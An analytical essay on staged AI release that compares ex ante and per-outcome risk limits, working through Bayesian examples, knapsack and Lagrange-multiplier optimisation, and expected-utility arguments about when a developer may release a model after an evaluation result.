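# Risk limits in staged AI release: total risk across evaluation outcomes or risk after each outcome

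## Staged release and the two places to set a risk limit

In a staged release, a developer gives an AI model to wider groups step by step, and decides before each step whether to go on, stop, or change the model and test again. The developer might first test the model in isolation, then let its own staff use it, then offer it to the public. Each test or period of limited use produces an evaluation outcome, a result on which the next decision can depend. The estimated probability that the model will do harm rises after an alarming result and falls after a reassuring one.

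Developers and regulators may also want to cap the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines such a cap as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Both limits are set per unit of exposure, an hour of flight or a year of running the plant.

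When a model is released in stages, the estimate of risk changes as results come in, so the cap must also specify which risk it applies to. An ex ante limit (Latin for "beforehand") of 1% would apply to the developer's whole plan, averaged over every result the tests might give. A per-outcome limit of 1% would apply to the risk that remains after a particular result. After an alarming result, one limit can permit further release while the other forbids it. Writers on AI release do not seem to have compared the two by name. Decision theory, constrained optimisation and moral philosophy all study problems with the same structure, but applying their results to AI takes some further derivation.

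### How staged release works

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company released four versions over nine months, growing from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. Between releases, its staff monitored public forums, and partner institutions studied questions such as how susceptible readers are to machine-written disinformation. The monitoring found some discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, which was one of several reasons OpenAI went on to release the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues point out that well-resourced groups, such as state-backed ones, are very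 hard to observe, so finding no direct misuse on public forums was evidence against harm but did not rule it out.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes staged release as a conditional rule: release a smaller model first, and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse is found. A release plan is a rule of this kind that is fixed in advance and covers every possible evaluation outcome. For example, a plan might be to release the model if the test result is reassuring and withhold it if the result is alarming, or to release it whatever the result.

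The meaning of "staged release" has changed since GPT-2. A forum post titled *Staged release* observes that discussion now mostly concerns models that outsiders use through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Developers stage the release of these models by limiting access at first, for example by admitting only a small number of users or not allowing fine-tuning (further training by the customer). *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer can easily update or withdraw a model during this early, hosted period, and that a fault does less damage if it surfaces while there are few users. Once the weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who has them can copy and run) are public, nobody can withdraw the model. A stage can also end before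 the developer intends it to. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recalls that Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

Most of what follows divides staged release into three steps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) separates development, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes much the same division. In the first step, the developer runs the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, and tests what the model can do and how it behaves. In the second, the developer's staff or a small outside group use it for real work. In the third, the developer releases it broadly, to paying customers or the general public.

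According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), the middle step, in which companies use their most advanced models internally, lasts weeks or months before a possible public release, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattack, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. This step carries risks of its own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that an internal research system might be able to run code on company servers and modify production systems, which a public chatbot cannot do.

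Between steps, the developer has to settle two questions listed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023): whether the model is safe to deploy at all, and what guardrails would make it safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that risk-management standards prescribe, in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards if it is too high, and assesses it again, until the risk is acceptable or the developer halts the deployment.

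In two cases from 2026, a result changed OpenAI's next decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that after further evaluations, the company went from thinking that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability to believing that it does, which leads to stronger safeguards.

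A limited stage can also lower the risk directly, apart from what the developer learns. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release, the developer may give a new system only to defenders for a time, which leaves attackers one generation behind. This early access beat immediate public release in 80% to 95% of random draws of the uncertain inputs. Those percentages come from a calibrated game and are a weak guide to the size of the effect in practice, but the mechanism is plausible.

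*Staged release* argues that staging adds little when a new model is only slightly ahead of existing ones, or when the developer already tests and monitors well. It makes an exception for models near the point where modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's finding about Astra suggests that at least one leading model now falls under this exception.

### What one test does to the estimate of risk

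An example with invented figures makes the two limits precise. Suppose 2% of models like the one in question are dangerous. A dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing serious harm if released broadly, and a safe one never causes it. The developer's sandbox test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 4% of safe ones.

The 2% is the prior, the probability before the test that the model is dangerous. The 80% and 4% are likelihoods, the probabilities of an alarm if the model is dangerous and if it is safe, respectively. After the test, the developer wants the posterior, the probability that the model is dangerous given the result.

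Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 9,800 would be safe. The test would raise an alarm for 160 of the dangerous ones and 392 of the safe ones.

| Evaluation outcome | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Harmful releases if all go out | Risk of harm per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 392 | 552 | 80 | 14.5% |
| Quiet | 40 | 9,408 | 9,448 | 20 | 0.21% |
| Either | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

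The same figures follow from two rules of probability. By the law of total probability, the chance of an alarm is the sum of the chances of the ways in which an alarm can come about. There are two ways here, a dangerous model that triggers the test and a safe one that does:

P(alarm) = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.016 + 0.0392 = 0.0552, or 5.52%.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior. It divides the part of that sum that belongs to dangerous models by the whole:

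P(dangerous, given an alarm) = 0.016 / 0.0552 ≈ 0.29.

So a model that sets off the alarm has a 29% chance of being dangerous. Although the test catches 80% of dangerous models, safe models are so much more common that they account for 71% of the alarms.

The conditional risk is the probability of harm if the developer releases the model, given the evaluation outcome observed. It equals the posterior probability that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the 50% chance that a dangerous model does harm on release. After an alarm it is 0.29 × 0.5, or about 14.5%. After a quiet result the posterior is 0.004 / 0.9448, about 0.42%, and the conditional risk is half of that, 0.21%. A quiet result is reassuring but doesn't prove the model is safe, because the test misses one dangerous model in five.

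Now suppose that the developer runs the test and releases the model whatever the result. The total risk of this plan is the probability of harm before any outcome is known. To find it, take each outcome that leads to release, multiply its probability by its conditional risk, and add up:

0.0552 × 0.145 + 0.9448 × 0.0021 ≈ 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010, or 1.0%.

This equals the risk of releasing with no test, 2% times 50%, because a test cannot make the release safer if its result changes nothing. Alarms occur in only 5.52% of cases but contribute 0.8 of the 1.0 percentage points of risk.

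This simplified example counts only harm from broad release of the model exactly as tested. It leaves out harm during testing and internal use, and assumes the developer cannot repair the model after an alarm or release it more narrowly. Narrower release can change a model's risk a lot. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a public API, below 1 for gated access and possibly above 1 for open weights. They present their numbers as illustrative. With several stages, the posterior after one result becomes the prior for the next. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a continual version of this for a deployed system, in which a probabilistic model predicts the system's next behaviour, compares the prediction with what the system does, and revises the risk estimate.

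Real risk figures are much harder to obtain than invented ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm for some risks, including cyber offence and loss of control over AI. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable and recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do and are easier to test. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that leading companies still rely on capability thresholds. An error in the 2% or the 4% would change every later number in the example, but the choice of where to apply the ceiling would remain.

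### The two limits, and a third quantity

An ex ante limit caps the release plan's total risk across all evaluation outcomes. A high risk after one outcome is therefore permissible if that outcome is rare enough, or if the plan is to withhold the model after others. A per-outcome limit caps the conditional risk after each outcome that leads to release, so low risk after one outcome doesn't permit risk above the limit after another.

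Let p(o) be the probability of outcome o, r(o) the risk conditional on that outcome, and c the ceiling. The ex ante limit requires that the sum of p(o) × r(o) over all outcomes that lead to release be at most c. The per-outcome limit requires that r(o) be at most c for each of those outcomes.

Take a ceiling of 1%, then, and suppose that the test has just raised an alarm. May the developer release this model?

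After an alarm, the ex ante limit still allows the developer to release the model, provided it had always planned to release regardless of the test result. That plan has a total risk of 1.0%, which is exactly at the ceiling. The per-outcome limit forbids release because the conditional risk after an alarm is 14.5%. Both limits use the same ceiling and the same evidence, but only the ex ante limit still counts the low prior probability of an alarm in the developer's favour after the alarm has happened.

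It is easy to confuse both limits with a ceiling on a third quantity, the probability of harm given that the model is released. This is the total risk divided by the probability that the plan leads to release:

risk given release = total risk / P(release).

For the plan that releases regardless, P(release) is 1, so the risk given release is 1.0%, the same as the total risk. A 1% ceiling on risk given release would therefore allow release after an alarm, which the per-outcome limit forbids. The two measures differ sharply for a perverse plan that releases the model only after an alarm. Its total risk is 0.8%, within the ex ante limit, because the plan usually ends with no release, but its risk given release is 14.5%. For a sensible plan, which releases only after a quiet result, the measures are nearly equal, with a total risk of 0.20% and a risk given release of 0.21%.

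Risk given release is at least as high as total risk, because it is total risk divided by the probability of release, which is at most 1. It is also an average of the conditional risks at which the developer releases, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A policy of keeping "the risk from released models" under 1% could refer to any of these three measures.

Public records of harm relate most directly to the third quantity, because they don't count models that never leave the sandbox. If a developer in the example ignored every alarm, about one in a hundred of its releases would do serious harm. An outsider who knew only that figure could not work out that about one in seven of the releases made after an alarm would do serious harm.

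## Calculating what each limit permits

The plans above came ready-made, and the only question was whether they met a limit. A developer has the problem the other way round. It knows the limit and wants the plan that does the most good without breaking it. To work that out, it needs four quantities for each evaluation outcome x (the formulas above wrote o):

- p(x), the probability of the outcome
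- r(x), the conditional risk after it
- b(x), the benefit the developer expects from releasing the model then
- d(x), the release decision, which is 1 for release, 0 for withholding, and a number in between if a lottery decides with that probability

The harm itself stays out of b(x), because here the limit is what controls it. The two ceilings may be different numbers, so let e be the ex ante limit and c the per-outcome limit. With Σ for a sum over all outcomes, the ex ante problem is to

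maximise Σ p(x) b(x) d(x), subject to Σ p(x) r(x) d(x) ≤ e.

The per-outcome problem has the same objective and a different constraint:

maximise Σ p(x) b(x) d(x), subject to d(x) = 0 wherever r(x) > c.

The ex ante constraint limits the total risk across all outcomes, so releasing after one outcome leaves less of the allowed risk for the others. The per-outcome constraint applies to each outcome separately, so the solution is to release whenever r(x) is at most c and the benefit is positive. Using a lottery to decide whether to release doesn't help meet this constraint, because it doesn't change the conditional risk, which is the risk if the model is released.

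Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, solve a problem of the ex ante form to redesign a scoring system that the American military used in the Vietnam War to rate the security of regions. They maximise the average benefit of the new scores while capping the probability, averaged over kinds of region, that the new scores do worse than the old ones. Since this average is a weighted sum of conditional risks, it is linear in the decisions, and standard optimisation methods apply. Nobody seems to have written down the corresponding problem for AI release, but the same mathematics applies if harm from release replaces doing worse than the old scores.

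### Meeting one limit by way of the other

A plan that meets the per-outcome limit also meets the ex ante limit at the same number. Wherever such a plan releases, r(x) is at most c, so

Σ p(x) r(x) d(x) ≤ Σ p(x) c d(x) = c × P(release) ≤ c.

A policy can meet the ex ante limit without meeting the per-outcome limit. In the running example with a 1% ceiling, releasing every model regardless of its evaluation result does this. Per 10,000 models, the stricter per-outcome limit prevents 80 harmful releases, which cuts total risk to 0.2%, but it also holds back 472 models that would have done no serious harm.

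The same gap appears in language model training. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a cost score that is above zero for an unsafe response and at or below zero for a safe one. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. Its average cost is negative, so it meets a limit of zero on the average even though one answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

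Risk below the ceiling after a quiet result can offset risk above it after an alarm. In the running example, the risk is 0.79 percentage points below the 1% ceiling after a quiet result and 13.5 points above it after an alarm. These differences are equal when weighted by the probability of each result. The quiet result doesn't literally cancel harm, because a probability of harm can't be negative.

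Peng and colleagues also tried both kinds of limit in training, starting from a model whose average cost was already acceptable although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the limit on the average did not make the model safer, while training that penalised every unsafe response reduced their number. This is to be expected, since a limit on the average adds no penalty for unsafe responses once the average is acceptable.

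*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless limits the average, arguing that a limit on every sample requires a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and makes the optimisation brittle. Peng and colleagues themselves call the search for a model that is safe on every response "notoriously challenging". This objection has little force for a release plan with two test results, because there are only two conditions to check. It would have more force if the test could return thousands of distinguishable results, each of them rare and its risk poorly known.

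### How much risk a rare outcome can carry

No term in the ex ante sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the limit. If the developer always releases after outcome x, then p(x) r(x) ≤ e, or

r(x) ≤ e / p(x).

An outcome with a 5% probability may therefore carry a risk of up to twenty times the limit, which is a 20% probability of harm if the limit is 1%. A 1% ex ante limit would also permit release after a result that made serious harm certain, provided that the result had at most a 1% chance of occurring and the plan took no other risk.

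A plan reaches the bound e / p(x) only if release after outcome x accounts for the whole limit e. If releases after other outcomes contribute a total risk of u, the bound falls to (e − u) / p(x). In the running example, e / p(x) for the alarm is 0.01 / 0.0552, or 18.1%. Release after a quiet result contributes 0.2 percentage points of risk, which lowers the bound to 14.5%, exactly the conditional risk after an alarm.

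*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the same arithmetic. It studies systems that pass a query along a chain of language models until one is confident enough to answer. Suppose one model in the chain answers 10 out of 100 queries and gets two wrong. Its error rate is 20% on the queries it answers, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the error rate over all queries. A 2% limit on that contribution would therefore allow the model to keep getting 20% of its answers wrong.

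A regulator can partly get the effect of a per-outcome limit by choosing a much lower ex ante limit. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a doctor who tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure will probably fall after treatment. The doctor's ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25. But they prove that a method with an overall error rate of at most α × δ has an error rate of at most α within any group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. The bound e / p(x) gives the same result for release. An ex ante limit of c × δ keeps the conditional risk at or below c after every outcome that has probability δ or more and always leads to release.

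A lower ex ante limit is a poor substitute for a per-outcome limit because it is too restrictive. Barber and colleagues point out that protecting every group of 10% at the 95% level by tightening the overall guarantee requires 99.5% prediction ranges for everybody, which would generally be extremely wide. In the running example, keeping the risk after an alarm to 1% would require an ex ante limit of 0.055%. Releasing after every quiet result would alone contribute 0.2%, so the developer could release after only 28% of quiet results and would have to withhold thousands of models whose conditional risk is 0.21%.

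### The best plan under an ex ante limit

An ex ante limit caps the total risk across evaluation outcomes. Releasing after outcome x adds p(x) r(x) to that total and p(x) b(x) to the expected benefit, so the benefit per unit of risk is b(x) / r(x). The best plan allows release after the outcomes with the highest ratios, adding them in descending order until the total risk reaches the limit.

Someone filling a knapsack with gold dust, silver dust and sand solves the same problem, with weight in place of risk. They first take the material with the most value per kilogram, then the next, and only as much of the last material as fits.

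Ranking results by their ratio of benefit to risk can give a different order from ranking them by risk alone. Suppose that one result leaves a conditional risk of 2% and a benefit of 1, and another leaves a risk of 4% and a benefit of 3, perhaps because it also shows that the model is unusually capable. The ratios are 50 and 75, so the ex ante plan gives priority to the riskier release. A per-outcome limit of 3% would forbid that release and allow the other.

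The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a limit with a charge. Let the developer pay λ for each unit of harm probability, and drop the limit. It then maximises

Σ p(x) d(x) [b(x) − λ r(x)].

Each outcome can now be decided separately. The developer should release if b(x) / r(x) is above λ and withhold if it is below. If the ratio equals λ, either choice is equally good. Here λ is the benefit that a release must bring per unit of harm probability it adds. The developer finds λ by starting at zero and raising it until the total risk falls to e. If the plan already meets the limit when λ is zero, the limit makes no difference.

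It takes only a few lines to show that no other plan does better. Call the plan with the right price d\*, and let d be any other plan within the limit. Where b(x) − λ r(x) is positive, d\* releases for certain, so d\*(x) is at least d(x). Where it is negative, d\* withholds, so d\*(x) is at most d(x). Either way the product of the two differences is at least zero, and

Σ p(x) [d\*(x) − d(x)] [b(x) − λ r(x)] ≥ 0.

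Multiplying out gives

benefit of d\* − benefit of d ≥ λ × (total risk of d\* − total risk of d).

If the multiplier is positive, the risk of d\* equals the limit and the risk of d is no higher, so the right-hand side is at least zero. If the multiplier is zero, the right-hand side is zero. In both cases, d\* brings at least as much benefit as d.

The idea also applies to decisions made over time. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) also treats the multiplier as a penalty rate, and includes the penalty in the reward at every step.

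### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Statisticians have used this kind of rule since 1933, when Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the Neyman-Pearson lemma. They wanted to decide whether an observation comes from a signal or from noise. They capped the probability of mistaking noise for a signal and asked which rule would then detect the most signals. The best rule is to divide the observation's probability under the signal hypothesis by its probability under the noise hypothesis, and to declare a signal when the ratio is above a threshold.

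*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a short teaching note, explains the lemma in economic terms. The benefit of declaring a signal at one more point is that point's probability if there is a signal, and the cost is its probability if there is only noise. Adding a point is worthwhile as long as its benefit is at least its cost multiplied by a price, and that price is the threshold in the lemma.

Staged release matches signal detection exactly if only safe models bring benefits. Releasing a safe model then corresponds to detecting a signal, and releasing a dangerous one to mistaking noise for a signal. A test result ranks higher the more likely a safe model is to produce it, relative to a dangerous one. In the running example, that ratio is 0.96 / 0.20 = 4.8 for a quiet result and 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05 for an alarm, so quiet results come first.

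The comparison also makes the 1% limit look worse. In the running example, this limit permits the release of every model, which is equivalent to using a test that mistakes noise for a signal every time, and statisticians rarely choose such a test.

### A riskier model, and a lottery

Now let the prior be 3% instead of 2%, and leave the test as it was.

| Evaluation outcome | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Harmful releases if all go out | Conditional risk |
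|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 240 | 388 | 628 | 120 | 19.1% |
| Quiet | 60 | 9,312 | 9,372 | 30 | 0.32% |
| Either | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |

Releasing everything now breaks a 1% ex ante limit, which allows 100 harmful releases per 10,000 models. Assume every release brings the same benefit. Releases after quiet results carry less risk for that benefit, so the developer releases after all of them, which uses 30 of the 100 harmful releases allowed. That leaves 70, but releasing after every alarm would add 120. The best plan is therefore to release after an alarm with probability 70 / 120, or about 58%. On average, this plan releases about 9,738 of the 10,000 models.

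Under this plan, raising the limit would add 628 / 120, or about 5.2, releases for each harmful one. If the regulator raised it from 1.0% to 1.1%, the developer would make about 52 more releases per 10,000 models, and 10 of them would do serious harm. The per-outcome limit of 1% requires at least 100 releases for each harmful one.

The lottery arises because the test puts all 628 alarms into one group, which is too large for what remains of the limit. Leaving the group out wastes 0.7 of the percentage point, whereas a lottery lets the developer include part of the group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states more generally that the optimal policy is randomised in constrained Markov decision processes, where someone acts repeatedly under limits on averages. With one limit, a single lottery is enough, because the cutoff already decides every outcome whose ratio lies above or below it.

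Choosing at random which models to release after an alarm keeps the plan's average risk within the limit, but it doesn't make any individual release safer. The random choice gives the developer no information about the model, so the 58% released are just as dangerous as the 42% withheld. Each has a 19.1% chance of doing serious harm.

The lottery here applies to every model that sets off the alarm, because the AI evaluation has only two results, "alarm" and "quiet". For many other statistical problems, it is fair to dismiss randomised tests as a boring technicality, as a footnote in *The Shadow Price of Power* does. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows why. It studies classifiers that may decline to answer when unsure, and finds that the best rule needs a lottery only for cases exactly at the cut-off. If the measurements are continuous,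 such cases usually have probability zero.

If the rules bar lotteries, the developer can withhold every model that triggers an alarm. Total risk falls to 0.3%, and the developer gives up about 366 releases per 10,000 models. It could instead make a narrower release after an alarm. If risk is proportional to exposure, which is a strong assumption, cutting exposure to 58% lowers the conditional risk to 11.1%. Total risk then meets the ex ante limit exactly, but the conditional risk is still far above a per-outcome limit of 1%.

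A finer test is a better remedy. Suppose the developer can divide the 628 alarms into 400 minor ones, of which 50 would lead to harm, and 228 major ones, of which 70 would. Releasing after quiet results and minor alarms gives 9,772 releases, 80 of them harmful. The lottery gave fewer releases, 100 of them harmful, because it chose among all the alarms at random, whereas the finer test lets the developer choose the safer ones.

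Without lotteries, however, the rule of taking the best ratio first can fail. Suppose instead that there are three grades of alarm:

| Grade of alarm | Models | Harmful releases if all go out | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Medium | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |
| Severe | 188 | 45 | 23.9% |

With 70 harmful releases left in the budget, the developer gets the most releases by going ahead after medium alarms and withholding after mild ones. Mild alarms are safer, but releasing after them would leave too little of the budget for medium alarms, the larger group. This is a knapsack problem, because the developer must release after every alarm in a group or none. A regulator who bars lotteries would probably also want to forbid releasing after one result while withholding after a safer one, at least when the benefits are equal.

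### What the calculation needs to know

The prior is the least certain number in the example, and it affects what one limit permits much more than what the other permits. The table varies only the prior, with the same test, equal benefits and a 1% ceiling throughout.

| Prior | Risk after quiet | Risk after alarm | Best plan, ex ante limit | Best plan, per-outcome limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 8.4% | Always release | Release after quiet |
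| 2% | 0.21% | 14.5% | Always release | Release after quiet |
| 3% | 0.32% | 19.1% | Release after quiet, and after 58% of alarms | Release after quiet |
| 5% | 0.54% | 25.6% | Release after quiet, and after 25% of alarms | Release after quiet |
| 10% | 1.13% | 34.5% | Release after quiet | Never release |

The per-outcome limit gives the same answer for any prior between about 0.1% and 8.9%, whereas the ex ante plan changes as soon as the prior passes 2%. A developer that believed the prior was 2% when it was really 3% would release after every alarm and run a total risk of 1.5%, which is 50% above the limit. At a prior of 10%, however, the risk after a quiet result is slightly above the per-outcome limit, so the developer is not allowed to release at all, however useful the model is.

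The ex ante calculation also needs more information. To apply a per-outcome limit, the developer has to estimate r(x) for the result it got. To find the best plan under an ex ante limit, it needs p(x) and r(x) for every possible result. Similarly, Franc and colleagues note that finding the exact cut-off for their classifiers is hard and requires knowing the full probability distribution.

An average, however, is easier to estimate from data than the risk at one particular result. Barber and colleagues discuss a proof that no useful method can guarantee its accuracy at every value of a continuous measurement without assumptions about the distribution. Something similar should hold for a finely graded AI evaluation. To say that the risk after a score of exactly 73 is below 1%, a developer has to assume that models with nearby scores are about equally dangerous. A test with only two results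 avoids this problem, but developers have too few past releases to estimate even two conditional risks from experience.

### What sets the cut-off

When all releases bring the same benefit b, the rule b / r(x) > λ becomes r(x) < b / λ. The best plan under an ex ante limit then sets a cut-off on conditional risk, as a per-outcome limit does. This cut-off is never below e, because releasing wherever r(x) is at most e always meets the ex ante limit. How far it exceeds e depends on how likely the other outcomes were.

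A finely graded test can show this without lotteries. Suppose the conditional risk after the test is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and the developer releases only if it is at most t. The probability of release is then t / 0.10 and the average risk on release is t / 2, so the total risk is t² / 0.20. Limiting the total risk to 1% gives a cut-off of about 4.5%. For a second developer, whose conditional risk after testing is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50%, the same calculation gives a cut-off of 10%.

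| Possible conditional risks | Cut-off, 1% ex ante limit | Cut-off, 1% limit on risk given release | Cut-off, 1% per-outcome limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 4.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 0 to 50% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The second developer's models are five times as risky on average, yet its cut-off is more than twice as high. It withholds 80% of its models, and each of those counts as zero in its total risk, so the models it releases can be riskier. If both developers get a result that puts the conditional risk at 8%, the first must withhold its model and the second may release. Both plans have a total risk of 1%, so someone who cares only about harm per model developed can accept this difference, but it will be harder to explain to the people exposed to the two models.

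A limit on risk given release averages risk only over released models, so withheld models no longer lower the average. Franc and colleagues analyse a limit of this kind. The best rule is again a cut-off on conditional risk, set at or above the limit. Releases with risk below the limit still offset releases with risk above it, which is why the cut-off in the table is 2% when the limit is 1%.

Statisticians have had much the same argument about multiple testing, where scientists examine many hypotheses at once. The usual measure is the false discovery rate, the average share of a study's announced findings that are false. *The edge of discovery* (2022) describes a case in which the weakest announced finding is false more than 30% of the time, and argues for weighing harms and benefits for each finding separately. If a false finding does ω times as much harm as a true one does good, a finding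 should be announced only if its own probability of being false is at most 1 / (1 + ω). Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, define a version of this probability that needs no prior, based on how often findings of a given strength are false. Thousands of hypotheses provide enough cases to estimate that frequency, but AI developers release only a handful of models a year, so a prior is hard for them to avoid.

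The cut-off 1 / (1 + ω) comes from a judgement about how bad a serious harm is relative to the benefit of a harmless release, and it doesn't depend on what other results the evaluation could have produced. A cut-off of 1% would mean that a serious harm is 99 times as bad as a harmless release is good. The ex ante limit also starts from a judgement, the choice of e, but its cut-off also depends on results the developer could have got but didn't. With equal benefits, both sides can agree that a developer should release below some level of conditional risk and withhold above it, but they disagree about whether that level may depend on the probabilities of those other results.

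## Whether to set a limit at all

A developer could also set no limit on risk and instead weigh possible harms against benefits, as in expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The developer would give every possible result a number, called its utility, and choose the option with the highest sum of utilities, each weighted by its probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a skin complaint with any of three drugs. The first is sure to relieve it without curing it. One of the other two is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, the first drug has an expected utility of 90 and the others have an expected utility of 0 each. The doctor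 should therefore prescribe the first drug, even though one of the others would certainly do more good.

### Planning in advance and deciding afterwards

Let H be the cost of a serious harm, in the same units as the benefit b(x). Releasing after outcome x then has an expected utility of b(x) − H r(x), and withholding has 0. A whole release plan has an expected utility of

Σ p(x) d(x) [b(x) − H r(x)].

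Suppose each release in the running example brings a benefit of 1 and a serious harm causes a loss of 100. With the original prior of 2%, the four possible plans without lotteries compare as follows.

| Release plan | Expected benefit | Expected cost of harm | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release after a quiet result only | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Release after an alarm only | 0.06 | 0.80 | −0.74 |
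| Always release | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The best plan is to release only after a quiet result. A developer that makes no plan and decides after seeing the test result will do the same. After a quiet result, release is worth 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, so the developer releases. After an alarm, release is worth 1 − 14.5 = −13.5, so the developer withholds.

This agreement holds for any number of outcomes. Each decision d(x) appears in only one term of the sum, so the developer maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. Since p(x) is positive, that means releasing where the bracket is positive and withholding where it is negative. The developer would calculate the same bracket after seeing x, so it would make the same decision then. The argument assumes only that the developer updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and doesn't change its mind about benefits and costs.

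A developer that maximises expected utility can decide what to do after one evaluation result without considering what it would have done after another. It automatically satisfies decision-tree consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. An ex ante limit removes this independence, because the risk the developer accepts after one result reduces the risk it can accept after others.

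The best plan under an ex ante limit used the same bracket, with the multiplier λ in place of H. Both are weights on harm, but H comes from a judgement about how bad the harm is, while λ is whatever number makes the plan fit the limit. With a prior of 3%, the 1% limit gave a λ of only about 5.2. If H is 100, the lottery plan that used up that limit has an expected utility of 0.97 − 1.00 = −0.03, slightly worse than releasing nothing, while releasing only after quiet results would be worth 0.64. The limit doesn't require anyone to use all of the allowance. The bad plan comes from maximising benefit alone and relying on the limit to control harm.

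Limits can also conflict with the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, you should choose A if you should choose it supposing that some event happens and also supposing that it doesn't, provided you have no influence on the event. Suppose a developer must pick one of two models to release before learning whether a certain software flaw is widespread, and there is a 50% chance that it is.

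| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw widespread | Benefit 10, risk 2% | Benefit 1, no risk |
| Flaw rare | Benefit 2, no risk | Benefit 3, no risk |

The developer seeks the most benefit while keeping its current estimate of the risk within a 1% limit. It would choose B if it knew that the flaw was widespread, because A would then break the limit, and also if it knew that the flaw was rare, because B would then bring more benefit. But since it doesn't know, it chooses A, which has an average risk of 1% and an average benefit of 6, compared with 2 for B. The example is contrived, but the conflict doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

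### Benefits, and the harm of delay

Rearranging the bracket gives the rule to release when r(x) is below b(x) / H. This resembles a per-outcome limit, except that the cut-off rises with the benefit. With H = 100, a benefit of 1 gives a cut-off of 1%, and a benefit of 3 gives 3%. The rule isn't always more permissive than a fixed limit. If a model's benefit is only 0.1, the cut-off is 0.1%, so the developer should withhold it even after a quiet result, which leaves a risk of 0.21%.

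Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, object that a fixed limit ignores how much good a release would do. For example, when the prior is 10%, the risk after a quiet result is 1.13%, so a 1% per-outcome limit forbids release. If the harm is counted as 100 units of lost benefit, the expected loss is 1.13 units, and any benefit above that would justify release.

Delay can make this worse. Suppose the model finds software flaws that defenders could then fix, and withholding it leaves a 2% chance of an equally serious harm that release would prevent. The limit still forbids release, so it raises the probability of serious harm from 1.13% to 2%, which is hard to defend on grounds of safety.

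Part of the remedy is to define the risk being limited more carefully. Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattack, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk that the AI causes. If the calculation also subtracts the harm that release prevents, the release in the example lowers the risk by 0.87 percentage points and passes. They also suggest setting higher limits where benefits are larger. Maritime regulators did something similar when they calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

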